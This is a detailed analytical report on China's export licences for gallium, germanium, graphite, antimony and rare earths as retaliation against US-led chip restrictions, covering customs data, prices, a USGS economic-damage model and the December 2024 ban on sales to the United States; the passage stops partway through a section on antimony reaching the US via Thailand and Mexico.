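# China's critical-mineral export controls as retaliation against chip restrictions

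## Minerals, chips and export licences: the background

Since August 2023, the Chinese government has required exporters to get a licence before shipping certain minerals abroad. It began with gallium and germanium, then added graphite and antimony, and in 2025 added rare earths, a family of 17 metallic elements used in strong magnets, lasers and electronics. For about eleven months it also banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All of these are critical minerals, meaning materials that are important to industry or defence and whose supply is easily disrupted.

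China's mineral export controls grew out of a dispute over semiconductors. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them, and the Netherlands and Japan later added their own limits. In *China's mineral export restrictions*, a study for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, Wachtmeister (2025) sees the mineral controls of 2023 and 2024 as mainly a response to these chip restrictions, and the rare-earth controls of 2025 as part of a wider tariff war. A truce that presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 has put several measures on hold. China has extended the pause on its ban on mineral exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, The Straits Times reported in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

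### What the minerals are for

Chipmakers combine gallium, a soft metal, with arsenic or nitrogen. Gallium arsenide chips handle radio signals in mobile phones, Wi-Fi equipment and guided munitions. Gallium nitride chips go into radars, data centres and efficient battery chargers, and demand for them is rising fast, according to Teer (2026), in *Beijing's critical raw material weapon*, for the EU Institute for Security Studies. The quantities are tiny. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), puts American imports of gallium metal in 2025 at about $15 million, but finds no effective substitute for gallium chips in many defence uses.

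Cable makers add germanium to the glass core of optical fibre to raise its refractive index, which keeps light from leaking out. Germanium is also transparent to part of the infrared spectrum, which makes it the standard material for night-vision lenses. The solar cells that power satellites sit on germanium wafers. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, the USGS yearbook chapter for 2023, also lists its use as a catalyst in making the plastic PET.

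Graphite, a form of carbon, is a bulk commodity. Stewart (2026) estimates in *Graphite (Natural)* that the world mined about 1.8 million tonnes in 2025. Steelmakers use it in heat-resistant linings and carmakers in brakes. It is strategically important because the anode (the negative electrode) of a lithium-ion battery is usually graphite. To make anode material, processors either grind natural flakes into small spheres or produce artificial graphite from coke. Antimony hardens lead, so it is used in vehicle batteries and bullets, and it is also an ingredient of flame retardants. Klochko (2026) estimates in *Antimony* that lead alloys and ammunition accounted for about 40% of American antimony use in 2025.

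Heavy rare earths matter chiefly because they help magnets withstand heat. The strongest permanent magnets are made of neodymium, iron and boron, and they weaken as they get hot. Manufacturers therefore add dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths, to magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and aircraft. Lighter elements can sometimes be used instead, with some loss of performance. The lithography machines that print chips also contain rare earths, so the mineral and chip disputes involve some of the same equipment. Heavy rare earths are also used in lasers, fibre optics, oil-refining catalysts and portable X-ray machines (Johnston, 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*).

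### Why refining matters more than ore

Geology explains only part of China's position. In 2023 China held about 40% of the world's rare-earth reserves and 28% of its natural graphite reserves, but mined 68% of the world's rare earths and 79% of its natural graphite, according to USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). It also accounted for 64% of world imports of metal ores, slag and ash by value. China's advantage lies in the plants that refine such material into metal pure enough to use.

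The Red Dog mine in Alaska produces zinc concentrate that contains germanium, but its owner, Teck, sends the concentrate to Canada, Asia, Europe and Australia for processing. In 2023 the United States produced no germanium metal or compounds from concentrate, so it had to import the metal despite mining the ore. Countries outside China with heavy rare-earth ore faced the same problem. Heavy rare earths are so chemically alike that separating them takes long sequences of solvent treatment, and some of the waste is radioactive. Teer found that nobody outside China was refining them on a commercial scale when China imposed its rare-earth licences in April 2025.

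Other countries could build refineries, and some are doing so, but at a high cost. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that building a refining project outside the dominant supplier costs between 20% and over 150% more, and running it costs about 50% more. Only one or two specialised firms supply the equipment for refining gallium to very high purity. In 2023, China banned the export of technology for processing and refining rare earths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. The head of the Belgian-French chemical company Solvay has said that his firm can refine all 17 rare earths, but that producing commercial volumes for European customers would not be profitable without state support.

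Another difficulty is that hardly anyone mines specifically for gallium or germanium. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains on average about 50 parts per million of gallium, or one tonne in every 20,000 tonnes of ore. Refineries that turn bauxite into alumina, the oxide from which smelters make aluminium, can extract the gallium from their process liquid if they have the equipment. Germanium comes mostly from the residues of zinc refining and from the ash of certain coals.

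High prices do less to raise the supply of gallium and germanium because both are by-products. When the copper price rises, copper companies mine more copper, but a higher gallium price does not lead an alumina refinery to process more bauxite, because gallium adds too little to its income. The refinery can only add equipment to recover more of the gallium already passing through, which takes time and some confidence that the price will last. According to the IEA, the supply of by-product metals in general responds less to demand and price. Producing more zinc or coal does not bring more germanium either, since only a few mines and plants recover it.

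In late November 2023, four months after China began requiring export licences for germanium, the metals company Nyrstar suspended mines in Tennessee because zinc prices had fallen and costs had risen. The mines' zinc concentrate contained recoverable germanium, but the rising price of germanium did not prevent the suspension.

Idle capacity in China also discourages new producers elsewhere. Schnebele puts Chinese capacity for primary gallium at 1,600 tonnes a year and Chinese output in 2025 at 900 tonnes. Investors must consider that Chinese plants could fill the market again as soon as a new refinery opens. Kazakhstan stopped producing primary gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016.

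### China's share at each stage

The figures below are the most recent available for a specific stage of production. Gallium and germanium have no mining row because they are by-products. Wachtmeister compiled his shares from British, American and IEA data without giving a year for each.

| Material | Stage | China's share | Year of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Primary refining | 99% | 2025 | Schnebele |
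| Germanium | Refining | 74% | 2024 | Teer |
| Germanium | Refining | 77% | 2023 | USGS |
| Germanium | Refining | 92% | not given | Wachtmeister |
| Natural graphite | Mining | 78% | 2025 | Stewart, from tonnages |
| Natural graphite | Spherical graphite for batteries | 99% | not given | Wachtmeister |
| Antimony | Mining | 36% | 2025 | Klochko, from tonnages |
| Antimony | Refining | 63% | not given | Wachtmeister |
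| Rare earths, all | Mining | 69% | 2025 | Teer |
| Rare earths, all | Refining | 91% | 2024 | Teer |
| Rare earths, all | Permanent magnets | 94% | 2024 | Teer |
| Rare earths, heavy | Refining | 99–100% | 2025 | Teer |

China's position is weakest in antimony. Its share of the world's mined antimony was 59% in 2023, according to the USGS study, and 36% in 2025, calculated from Klochko's tonnages. Part of that fall comes from changes in the estimates, because Klochko also made large revisions to the 2024 figures for China, Russia and several other producers. China's hold on permanent magnets is much stronger but fairly new. It made only about half of the world's supply two decades ago, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*.

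Published estimates of China's share of germanium production run from about 60% to 92%, mainly because most producers do not publish their output, so the world total is unknown. Tolcin could only place the 2023 total between 100 and 200 tonnes, and Tolcin's 2026 summary, also titled *Germanium*, gives no Chinese share and calls the available estimates "difficult to verify". The 77% in the table comes from dividing Chinese output of 154 tonnes by an assumed world total of 200 tonnes, a figure USGS carried over from 2020. Dividing the same 154 tonnes by 167, which is also within Tolcin's range, gives 92%.

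Scrap also complicates the estimates. Recycled metal is a large part of germanium supply, so China's share of primary output will generally be higher than its share of total supply. Some of the lower figures are old. *Critical Minerals and the U.S.-China Chip War* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives 67%, based on the USGS data of the time. The origin of the often repeated 60% is harder to trace. It is close to the share of China's two largest producers alone, which together reported about 114 tonnes in 2023, or 57% if world output was 200 tonnes. A share of at least 70% looks more likely than 60%, though the evidence does not allow much more precision.

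Between 2020 and 2023 China accounted for 68% of world gallium exports by value and 41% of germanium metal exports. These shares were well below its shares of production because Chinese factories use much of the metal themselves. Some of it leaves the country in finished products, which export licences for the raw metal do not cover.

### The chip restrictions

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and of equipment for making advanced semiconductors. It argued that China used them to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Under the foreign direct product rule, the restrictions also covered some foreign-made goods whose makers relied on American technology. The United States still needed its allies' cooperation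 because Dutch and Japanese firms make much of the equipment. The Netherlands, home of ASML, the leading producer of advanced chip-printing machines, joined in March 2023, and Japan followed later that month; neither named China as the target. On 17 October 2023 BIS tightened its limits on both chips and equipment, after the American chip designer Nvidia had produced chips for China that fell just within the earlier limits. On 2 December 2024 it announced further controls aimed at China's ability to make advanced chips at home, which it linked to weapons and artificial intelligence.

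### How a Chinese export licence works

The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets the Chinese state require licences to export dual-use items, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Regulations that took effect in December 2024 set out the licensing procedure. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issues the controls and grants the licences. It adds items to its control list through numbered announcements, which is how each mineral came under control.

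The exporter in China applies for the licence. It must state what it is shipping, who the end user is and what the goods are for, and provide the end user's undertaking not to change the use or pass the goods on without consent. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* describes how the first gallium and germanium licences required exporters to disclose their clients' end uses. Officials have since asked for much more, including sensitive intellectual property and details of production sites and products, according to Teer, who interviewed European companies.

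The official review of a licence application takes 45 working days, according to the German industry blog Xpert.Digital. An ordinary licence covers one end user for up to a year. A general licence covers repeated shipments for up to three years. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began issuing general licences for rare earths in late 2025, but only to selected exporters. MOFCOM also keeps a list of foreign organisations that it bars from receiving controlled goods.

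Exporters can still ship controlled minerals if they obtain a licence, and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has said that it approves exports that meet the rules. But the ministry decides which exports qualify, and "national security and interests", the reason it usually gives for the controls, is a broad standard. A factory with three weeks of metal in stock may stop work before it learns whether its next shipment has been approved. Article 48 of China's Export Control Law explicitly provides for retaliation, allowing China to take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to the detriment of China's security and interests.

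Article 49 of the 2024 regulations extends the system to trade between other countries. It lets MOFCOM require a licence when a foreign company sells a Chinese-origin item on to a third country, when a foreign-made product contains certain Chinese items, or when the foreign maker used certain Chinese technology. The law firm White & Case, in *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, likens this to American controls on "reexport". American law has close equivalents for the last two cases in the de minimis rule, which controls a foreign-made good once its share of American content passes a threshold, and the foreign direct product rule. MOFCOM first used the power in October 2025.

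The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. They argued that a state controlling the hub of a network can watch what passes through it and cut others off. Licensing mineral exports lets a state do both, since applications give it information and a refusal stops the shipment.

Some proposals for international agreements on AI would have members impose trade costs on countries that stay out or break the rules. China was in a similar position under the chip restrictions, in that a group of countries was withholding chips it badly wanted and it could withhold minerals in return. But the restrictions were not a penalty for staying out of such an agreement, and nobody offered to lift them if China joined one. Combs (2025), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called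 China's export controls "a materially impactful means of retaliation" and warned that China had significant leverage left. It is unclear whether trade penalties would still bring a non-member into an AI agreement if it could retaliate, or whether the members would be the ones to look for a way out.

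## The licences of 2023 and 2024: gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony

### Gallium and germanium

On 3 July 2023 MOFCOM and China's customs administration announced that exporters would need a licence from 1 August to ship gallium and germanium products. Days earlier, the Dutch government had announced new limits on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration was also reportedly considering tighter limits on AI chips, according to *China Imposes New Export Controls on Two Minerals* (2023), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown.

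China's MOFCOM Announcement No. 23 of 2023 covered eight gallium items and six germanium items, the state newspaper Global Times (2023) reported. IEA's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control of Items Related to Gallium* lists them by name. The gallium items are the metal and seven compounds, including the arsenide and nitride used in chips. The germanium items include the metal, refined ingots, the dioxide, the tetrachloride and the wafers on which manufacturers grow other materials. Finished chips, lenses and cables are not on the list.

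MOFCOM gave "national security and interests" as its reason, and a government spokeswoman said that China's export controls were non-discriminatory. However, *Export curbs imposed on gallium and germanium* (Zhong and Ma, 2023), in the government-owned China Daily, quoted Han Xiaomin, the head of a Chinese semiconductor research firm, who thought the two metals' military uses were a good reason to control them but added that the move might be a countermeasure against the American-led chip restrictions.

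The customs data are better evidence of retaliation than the timing. MOFCOM's licensing rule covered all destinations, but the ministry applied it very differently among them. The United States had been one of the main buyers of Chinese germanium, and Wachtmeister found that shipments there stopped completely once licensing began. Gallium shipments to the United States also stopped, as did sales of both metals to the Netherlands. Germanium exports to Hong Kong, previously quite large, ended too, perhaps because traders there had been passing the metal on to countries China now wanted to cut off.

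For its first two months, the licensing requirement stopped almost all Chinese exports of wrought gallium and germanium, whatever their destination. Blackwood and DeFilippo (2024), in *Germanium and Gallium*, a briefing from the US International Trade Commission, report Chinese customs figures for wrought metal, which has already had some processing. China exported 6,876 kg of gallium and 7,965 kg of germanium in July 2023, and none of either in August. The state news agency Xinhua (2023) reported that MOFCOM said on 21 September it had approved some applications, but September's exports were only 1 kg of germanium. In October, China exported 227 kg of gallium and 590 kg of germanium, about 3% and 7% of July's amounts.

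Licences remained slow and unpredictable after that. Early in 2024, traders told the price-reporting firm Fastmarkets that approvals took more than a month and followed no clear standard. One Chinese gallium trader thought the process had tightened again after November, even for Japan and South Korea (*China’s gallium export control continues to squeeze market, despite higher December exports*).

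To measure the lasting effect, Wachtmeister compared average monthly exports from January 2022 to June 2023 with those from January 2024 to October 2025, leaving out the turbulent half-year in between. Germanium exports fell by 60%. Exports of unwrought gallium, the raw metal, fell by 66%, with several months at or near zero in 2025, but exports of wrought gallium fell by only 4%. This difference suggests that retaliation was not the only motive. China would also restrict raw metal but not processed goods if it wanted to keep the more profitable stages of production at home. Wachtmeister lists this among several aims that could accompany deterring the United States.

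Gallium cost $250–265 per kg in Rotterdam on 30 June 2023, according to Fastmarkets, and Burton (2023), in *China’s ‘first warning shot’ on export controls causes 27% jump in price*, put the rise over the week of the announcement at 27%. By February 2024 the Rotterdam price was $500–550, nearly double the price inside China. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* attributes the gap to reduced Chinese exports. Chinese gallium prices later fell, partly because solar manufacturers in China had moved away from technologies that use the metal. The gap lasted because traders were not free to buy the surplus in China and sell it in Rotterdam.

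Most of the rise in European germanium prices came a year after the licences took effect. Chinese prices were climbing at the same time, so demand inside China probably explains part of the European rise. Gallium and germanium prices both jumped in the summer of 2025, when licensing tightened again. In late July European buyers were paying $850–900 per kg for gallium and $4,100–4,400 for germanium, according to Argus' *European Ga, Ge prices surge on supply squeeze* (2025).

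The truce has not brought prices down. It suspended China's December 2024 ban on sales to American buyers but did not mention the licences of 2023, and CSIS reports that gallium has since reached a record of $1,850 per kg. In May 2026 China exported gallium only to Japan, sending 6,000 kg, according to Asian Metal's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after four-month hiatus* (2026). Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026) reported that by September 2026 gallium and germanium cost nine to ten times as much as in 2023, and that one infrared-optics company said it had halved its use of germanium in 18 months by redesigning products.

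### Graphite

BIS tightened the chip restrictions on 17 October 2023. Three days later MOFCOM announced controls on graphite, to start on 1 December. The content of the announcement suggests that the controls were not retaliation, although their timing suggests retaliation more strongly than that of the other two measures.

China had controlled graphite exports since 2006 under rules it called temporary, a practice the law firm Hogan Lovells described as long-standing. The new notice abolished those rules and made some of the controls permanent. *China includes 3 graphite items on dual-use export control list* (Zhong, 2023) reports that China kept controls on three sensitive types of graphite and dropped them for five others, such as the carbon electrodes used in steel furnaces. The ministry said that other countries also control such items, that it was meeting its non-proliferation obligations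 and that it had told the countries concerned in advance.

*China's Graphite Controls* (2024), the supply-chain firm Interos's translation of the notice, gives the technical limits. Artificial graphite needs a licence if it is more than 99.9% pure, stronger than 30 megapascals and denser than 1.73 grams per cubic centimetre. Natural flake graphite needs one in every form, including the small spheres that go into battery anodes.

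Officials probably needed more than three days to revise a 17-year-old list, so they may well have had the revision ready and chosen when to publish it. Graphite is also an odd response to a chip rule, since restricting it mostly hurts battery and car makers. Wachtmeister suggests that the restriction was partly a warning to the European Union, which was investigating Chinese subsidies for electric cars.

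MOFCOM approved the first graphite exports within two weeks of the start date, according to Global Times' *China approves graphite exports under optimized control measures* (2023), whereas gallium and germanium exporters had waited seven weeks. Foreign buyers had stocked up in November. Exports dipped and then recovered, with flake graphite back to its earlier level by June 2024. The European price rose by about 15% in the six months after the controls began and then fell back, which traders blamed on weak demand, as sales of electric cars were growing more slowly than expected.

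China stopped selling natural graphite to India when the licences began, although India had been a major customer and had no part in the chip restrictions. Exports of the two battery-grade forms of graphite also fell by almost a fifth on average, but weak demand and buyers' earlier stockpiling make it hard to say how much of that fall was due to licensing.

### Antimony

On 15 August 2024 MOFCOM announced that exports of antimony ore, metal and oxide, among other items, would require licences from 15 September. It also restricted exports of the technology for smelting antimony and separating it from gold. The same notice, No. 33 of 2024, also covered equipment and technology for making synthetic diamond, according to the IEA's *Export Controls on Antimony and Other Items*.

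The antimony controls had no obvious trigger. Wachtmeister's timeline shows no major chip restriction in the ten months before the announcement. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation and said it was not targeting any country (Xinhua, 2024). It also opposed the use of goods from China to undermine the country's sovereignty, security and development interests but did not elaborate, according to ABC News' *China will limit exports of antimony*. The Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes reported that observers widely saw the measure as retaliation for American, Dutch and Japanese chip limits.

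The antimony controls also have a commercial explanation. CSIS's *China's Antimony Export Restrictions* found that China's share of world antimony exports had fallen from 41% in 2018 to 23% in 2022 because Chinese industry was using more of the metal. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had raised demand for ammunition. The price had doubled since the start of 2024, to a record of $22,000 a tonne, before any licence requirement took effect. A government worried about domestic shortages would have had reason to restrict exports even without the dispute over chips.

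In the first three months of antimony licensing, American imports of antimony from China fell by 97%, Gracelin Baskaran of CSIS told Inside Trade. China's sales of unwrought antimony to Europe ended apart from one tiny shipment to Belgium, and the only other buyers were Japan, South Korea and Thailand. Sales of antimony oxide to India stopped.

Wachtmeister puts the peak European antimony price, in June 2025, at 437% above its January 2023 level. Much of that rise came before the licences. From $22,000 in August 2024, the price rose to a record of around $59,750 in the summer of 2025, about 2.7 times as high. It has since dropped to $18,300–19,000, less than before China announced the controls. These later figures are Fastmarkets prices quoted in *Antimon vor dem Stichtag* (2026), an article paid for by an antimony mining company, which had no incentive to understate the price.

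### How the four minerals compare

The table uses Wachtmeister's figures to compare monthly averages for Chinese exports to the whole world before and after each control. The unit value is the value per kilogram that exporters declared to customs. Every "after" period ends in October 2025, so it includes the months when China banned sales to the United States.

| Product | Change in export volume | Change in unit value |
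|---|---|---|
| Gallium, unwrought | −66% | −19% |
| Gallium, wrought | −4% | −1% |
| Germanium, wrought | −60% | +56% |
| Natural flake graphite | +2% | −30% |
| Artificial graphite | +19% | −45% |
| Spherical graphite | −19% | −28% |
| Coated spherical graphite | −17% | −17% |
| Antimony, unwrought | −94% | +131% |
| Antimony oxides | −80% | +116% |

The same kind of licence nearly stopped antimony exports, cut raw gallium exports sharply and hardly changed flake graphite exports. Export volumes depend first on how many licences MOFCOM grants, and it seems to have granted graphite licences freely. Tight limits on graphite would also have hurt Chinese producers, who were already selling into a weak market. The graphite market is much larger and has more suppliers outside China, but this explains the mild effect on prices better than it explains the export volumes.

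Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the export revenue China lost. Revenue fell by about 70% for unwrought gallium and about 85% for unwrought antimony, because prices did not rise enough to make up for lost volume. The European spot price of gallium rose by as much as 365%, but Chinese exporters did not receive a higher price for the raw metal. Wachtmeister notes that the customs figure mixes long-term contracts with spot sales. Traders who already held gallium outside China probably earned most of the difference. The sums are small for an economy of China's size, which is partly why these metals are cheap to restrict.

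### The USGS estimate of the damage

In October 2024 the US Geological Survey published an estimate of what a complete cut-off of Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the United States. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effects of China withholding 10% to 100% of its net exports for up to a year, using data from 2021 and 2022, before the licences.

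They began with the world market outside China. In 2022 China's net exports were 159 tonnes of gallium and 35 tonnes of germanium. When these disappear, owners of stocks can sell some of them and producers elsewhere can use spare capacity. The price rises until the remaining supply meets demand, and the size of the rise depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. From past data the team estimated these values:

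| | Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | −0.53 | 0.40 |
| Germanium | −0.245 | 0.69 |

All four are below 1 in size, so neither buyers nor sellers adjust much. If *p* is the new price divided by the old one, gallium demand becomes *p* to the power −0.53, as a share of its former level, and supply becomes *p* to the power 0.40, minus the share that China has withheld. The new price is the one at which the two are equal. The supply formula no longer holds once producers outside China run out of spare capacity. For gallium, this happens in the central case when China withholds almost everything (99.8%). Beyond that point, the price has to rise until demand falls to match the available supply.

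A complete cut-off of Chinese gallium exports would leave the rest of the world with 39.5% less of the metal and raise its price to a little over 2.5 times the previous level. A germanium cut-off would reduce supply by only 5.5% and raise the price by 26%. The difference comes largely from stocks and other producers. By one estimate, existing germanium stocks could replace up to 58% of China's net exports.

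To estimate the effect on the American economy, Nassar and colleagues assumed that American users lose the same proportion of their gallium as everyone else outside China. They used input-output tables, which record how much each of 405 American industries buys from every other. For each industry that uses gallium, they also estimated what portion of its output contains the metal. If that portion is 10%, an industry that loses 39.5% of its gallium has to cut its total output by about 4%, since the other 90% of its output does not need gallium. In earlier models, an industry's entire output depended on the mineral, which greatly exaggerates the effect of a shortage when a metal has such specialised uses.

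A cut in one industry then spreads to others. If chipmakers produce less, the firms that assemble circuit boards, car electronics and computers have fewer chips, and the chipmakers buy less from their own suppliers. Many combinations of output across the 405 industries would be consistent with the shortage. The team assumed that firms and households try to keep up their usual purchases, so it used a computer to find the combination closest to the economy before the disruption. This combination minimises the sum of the squared changes in sales between industries, in sales to final buyers and in value added (each industry's contribution to GDP). No industry may exceed its capacity, and total metal use may not exceed the available supply. Finally, the team subtracted the higher cost of the metal from the profits of the industries that buy it directly.

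| Net exports withheld | Fall in US GDP, central case | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| All germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The range comes from setting the main inputs to favourable and unfavourable values, and is not a statistical confidence interval. The loss from both metals together is slightly smaller than the sum of the two separate losses, because a shortage of either metal would make some of the same industries cut output. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* gives the gallium loss as $8 billion, which is the unfavourable case, not the central one.

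Semiconductor manufacturers bear 46.5% of the gallium loss, and the rest is spread over many industries. Higher metal prices account for only about 6% of the gallium loss and 2% of the germanium loss. Almost all of the damage comes from lost production, since a chip is worth far more than the gallium in it. The $3.1 billion loss was only about 0.013% of American GDP in 2021.

Some omissions make this figure too low. The largest is that the team counted only metal, compounds and wafers entering the United States. If a factory in Taiwan or Japan cannot get gallium and stops making a component that American firms import, the estimate leaves out that loss. The omission could be large, because official figures put American gallium consumption at about 20 tonnes a year, while CSIS estimates that it could be as high as 200 tonnes after counting the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and LEDs. The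 team also treated different forms of each metal as interchangeable, although a plant that makes one form may be unable to make another. GDP also does not measure the military effect of a radar arriving late.

Other simplifications may make the figure too high. In the model, neither industries nor customers can switch to a rival technology, for example from optical fibre to wireless links. This assumption is reasonable for a year but less so for three.

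The price forecasts have been too low. Gallium was expected to rise just over 2.5 times in a complete cut-off. Its European price had risen more than 4.6 times by the autumn of 2025, while China was still exporting some raw gallium, and the record of $1,850 is about seven times the price of June 2023. The germanium forecast was further off. China cut its exports by 60%, and the price rose fivefold, although the model predicted almost no change because stocks would cover nearly all of the reduction.

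The team's assumption about stocks is probably a large part of the explanation. It expected owners to release them in a shortage, but many buyers instead bought more than they needed. An executive at the American company Edmund Optics told Reuters, in a report carried by Kitco, that some customers now buy germanium before they have finished designing the product. The forecast also covered one year and assumed unchanged demand, whereas demand has grown since 2023 with data centres and fibre networks.

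The error matters less for GDP than it might seem, because price plays such a small part in the total. But the high prices may mean that less metal is reaching users than the team expected. At five times the old price, the team's demand formula implies that germanium use outside China would fall by about a third, not 5.5%. At 4.65 times the old price, gallium use would fall by about 56%. These are upper estimates, since panic buying pushed up the peak prices, but they suggest that the central figure for germanium in particular is too low.

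### What the licences achieved

Wachtmeister thinks the main aim of the 2023 and 2024 controls was probably to deter further chip restrictions. If so, they failed. BIS tightened its rules on 17 October 2023, eleven weeks after the gallium and germanium licences took effect, and announced another large package on 2 December 2024, eleven weeks after the antimony licences took effect. According to Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs*, the 2024 package extended the controls to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and put 140 more companies on the American trade blacklist. Washington might have gone further without the mineral controls, but there is no evidence that it held anything back because of them.

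American officials had little reason to feel threatened at the time. The United States had never bought most of its raw gallium directly from China, and after August 2023 it could still buy from Japan and Germany. The government also held a reserve of germanium, including about 14 tonnes of metal in September 2022, though none of gallium. Chip companies told investors to expect no material impact, and in late 2024 Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, said there were other sources of gallium. CSIS argues that these sources were less secure than they seemed, because refiners in Japan and Germany themselves depend on Chinese metal.

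Licences are also a weak way to punish one country. In August 2024 Trivium China (2024), a consultancy, doubted that they would work as targeted retaliation, since a third country can buy the metal and resell it. The United States has had the same problem with chips smuggled into China. China could prevent resale by stopping all exports, but that would also punish countries with which it has no dispute.

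A more modest reading is that China meant the licences as a warning. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* describes the gallium and germanium controls this way, arguing that China began with gallium because it could show its ability to disrupt Western defence production without doing much damage to its own economy. Trivium China likewise called the Chinese response before December 2024 "measured and relatively restrained". This reading fits the graphite licences, which MOFCOM granted quickly. It fits gallium and germanium less well, since American buyers could get neither metal directly from China from the day the controls took effect. Washington could easily have overlooked such a warning, because the formal rule did not mention the United States and the shortage took time to appear.

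Warnings also have a drawback for the country that gives them. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) found that the 2023 licences led foreign companies to build up stocks, and argued that using mineral controls as a weapon would gradually make them less effective by giving other countries a reason to develop their own supply. Supply outside China has been slow to develop. The consultancy Project Blue estimates that China still produced 98.9% of primary gallium and 68.6% of germanium in 2025, according to Kitco.

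The licences may have been most useful to China as a source of information. Every application must include end-use details, and graphite exporters must also submit the contract and a description of the importer. After a year or two of applications, officials would know which foreign companies depend on each mineral and who sells to whom. The Carnegie Endowment calls the early licences "mapping tools". Hendrix (2025), an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, argues in the memo *China, Mineral Coercion, and US National Security Risks* that licensing gives China useful intelligence about the American economy, which it would lose by banning exports outright.

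The evidence that this was the purpose is indirect. Any government that licenses dual-use goods has to ask who will use them, and American licence forms require similar information. The information is valuable to China either way. A refiner in a third country that sells Chinese gallium on to American customers now has to worry that MOFCOM will find out and refuse its next licence. China was also collecting data on minerals it had not yet restricted. In November 2023 Trivium China noted a new rule that required rare-earth exporters to report every shipment to the ministry. Those exporters did not need licences until seventeen months later.

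## The ban on sales to the United States, December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS tightened the chip restrictions again. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes new limits on chipmaking tools, software and memory. It also describes a de minimis threshold of zero for certain foreign-made tools, which fall under American control when bound for China if they contain any American chip. A toolmaker in a third country could therefore need an American licence to sell to a Chinese customer.

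MOFCOM responded the next day with Notice No. 46, which took effect immediately. Its earlier mineral controls had begun four to six weeks after it announced them, but this time buyers had no chance to stock up first.

### The terms of Notice No. 46

The notice is only a few sentences long, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides a full English translation in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). One clause prohibits the export of any dual-use item to American military users or for military uses. The clause applies to everything on China's control list, so it covers far more than minerals.

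The other clause "in principle" prohibits exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, even if the buyer is a civilian company. Graphite exporters face stricter checks on who will use the material and for what. The words "in principle" leave MOFCOM free to make exceptions. CSIS calls the rule a presumption of denial, meaning officials will refuse an application unless there is a special reason to approve it.

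MOFCOM also threatened to investigate and hold legally liable anyone from any country who passed Chinese-made goods on to an American buyer in breach of the notice. According to CSIS, this was the first time China had asserted the power over foreigners that it wrote into its Export Control Law in 2020. MOFCOM did not require foreign companies to apply for licences to resell Chinese goods to each other until October 2025.

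On the first working day of 2025 MOFCOM named some of the buyers it was targeting, barring exports of dual-use items to 28 American entities, including the defence company General Dynamics, according to *China's Counterstrike* by Lu, Du and Qin in the Chinese magazine Caixin Weekly. MOFCOM has suspended the ban on the four materials since November 2025, but the ban on military users remains in force, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

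### How much changed in December 2024

CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* describes the notice as the first Chinese mineral restriction to target the United States alone and the first to respond directly to restrictions on advanced technology. The first claim is correct for written rules, but in practice Chinese customs had recorded no gallium or germanium shipments to the United States since August 2023, and China had once withheld rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute. The second claim is weaker, because CSIS also describes the 2023 controls as retaliation for chip restrictions. However, observers had to infer the motive in 2023, whereas in December 2024 MOFCOM acted within a day, named the United States and accused Washington of "weaponizing" trade and technology.

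The notice's threat to resellers was the part most likely to reduce the amount of metal reaching American factories. CSIS was right that American companies had already lost their direct supplies from China, but its view that the ban was largely symbolic leaves out this threat. Wachtmeister points out that naming the United States made the threat possible. MOFCOM could hardly forbid companies in Japan or Germany to resell gallium to Americans while it maintained that its controls were not aimed at any country.

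Foreign refiners already had reason to fear losing their Chinese supply if they sold to Americans, and the American market is too small to be worth that risk. CSIS therefore expected some foreign suppliers to drop their American customers. Lu and colleagues found that overseas traders had become wary of shipping to the United States. Within about a month, the price of gallium rose by 15.4%, antimony by 7.7% and germanium by 4%.

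### Antimony from Thailand and Mexico

Other traders took the risk. Reuters searched customs and shipping records for them in the summer of 2025, and BNN Bloomberg published the results in *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban*. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in almost the entire previous three years. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter. Mexico's reopened only in April 2025.

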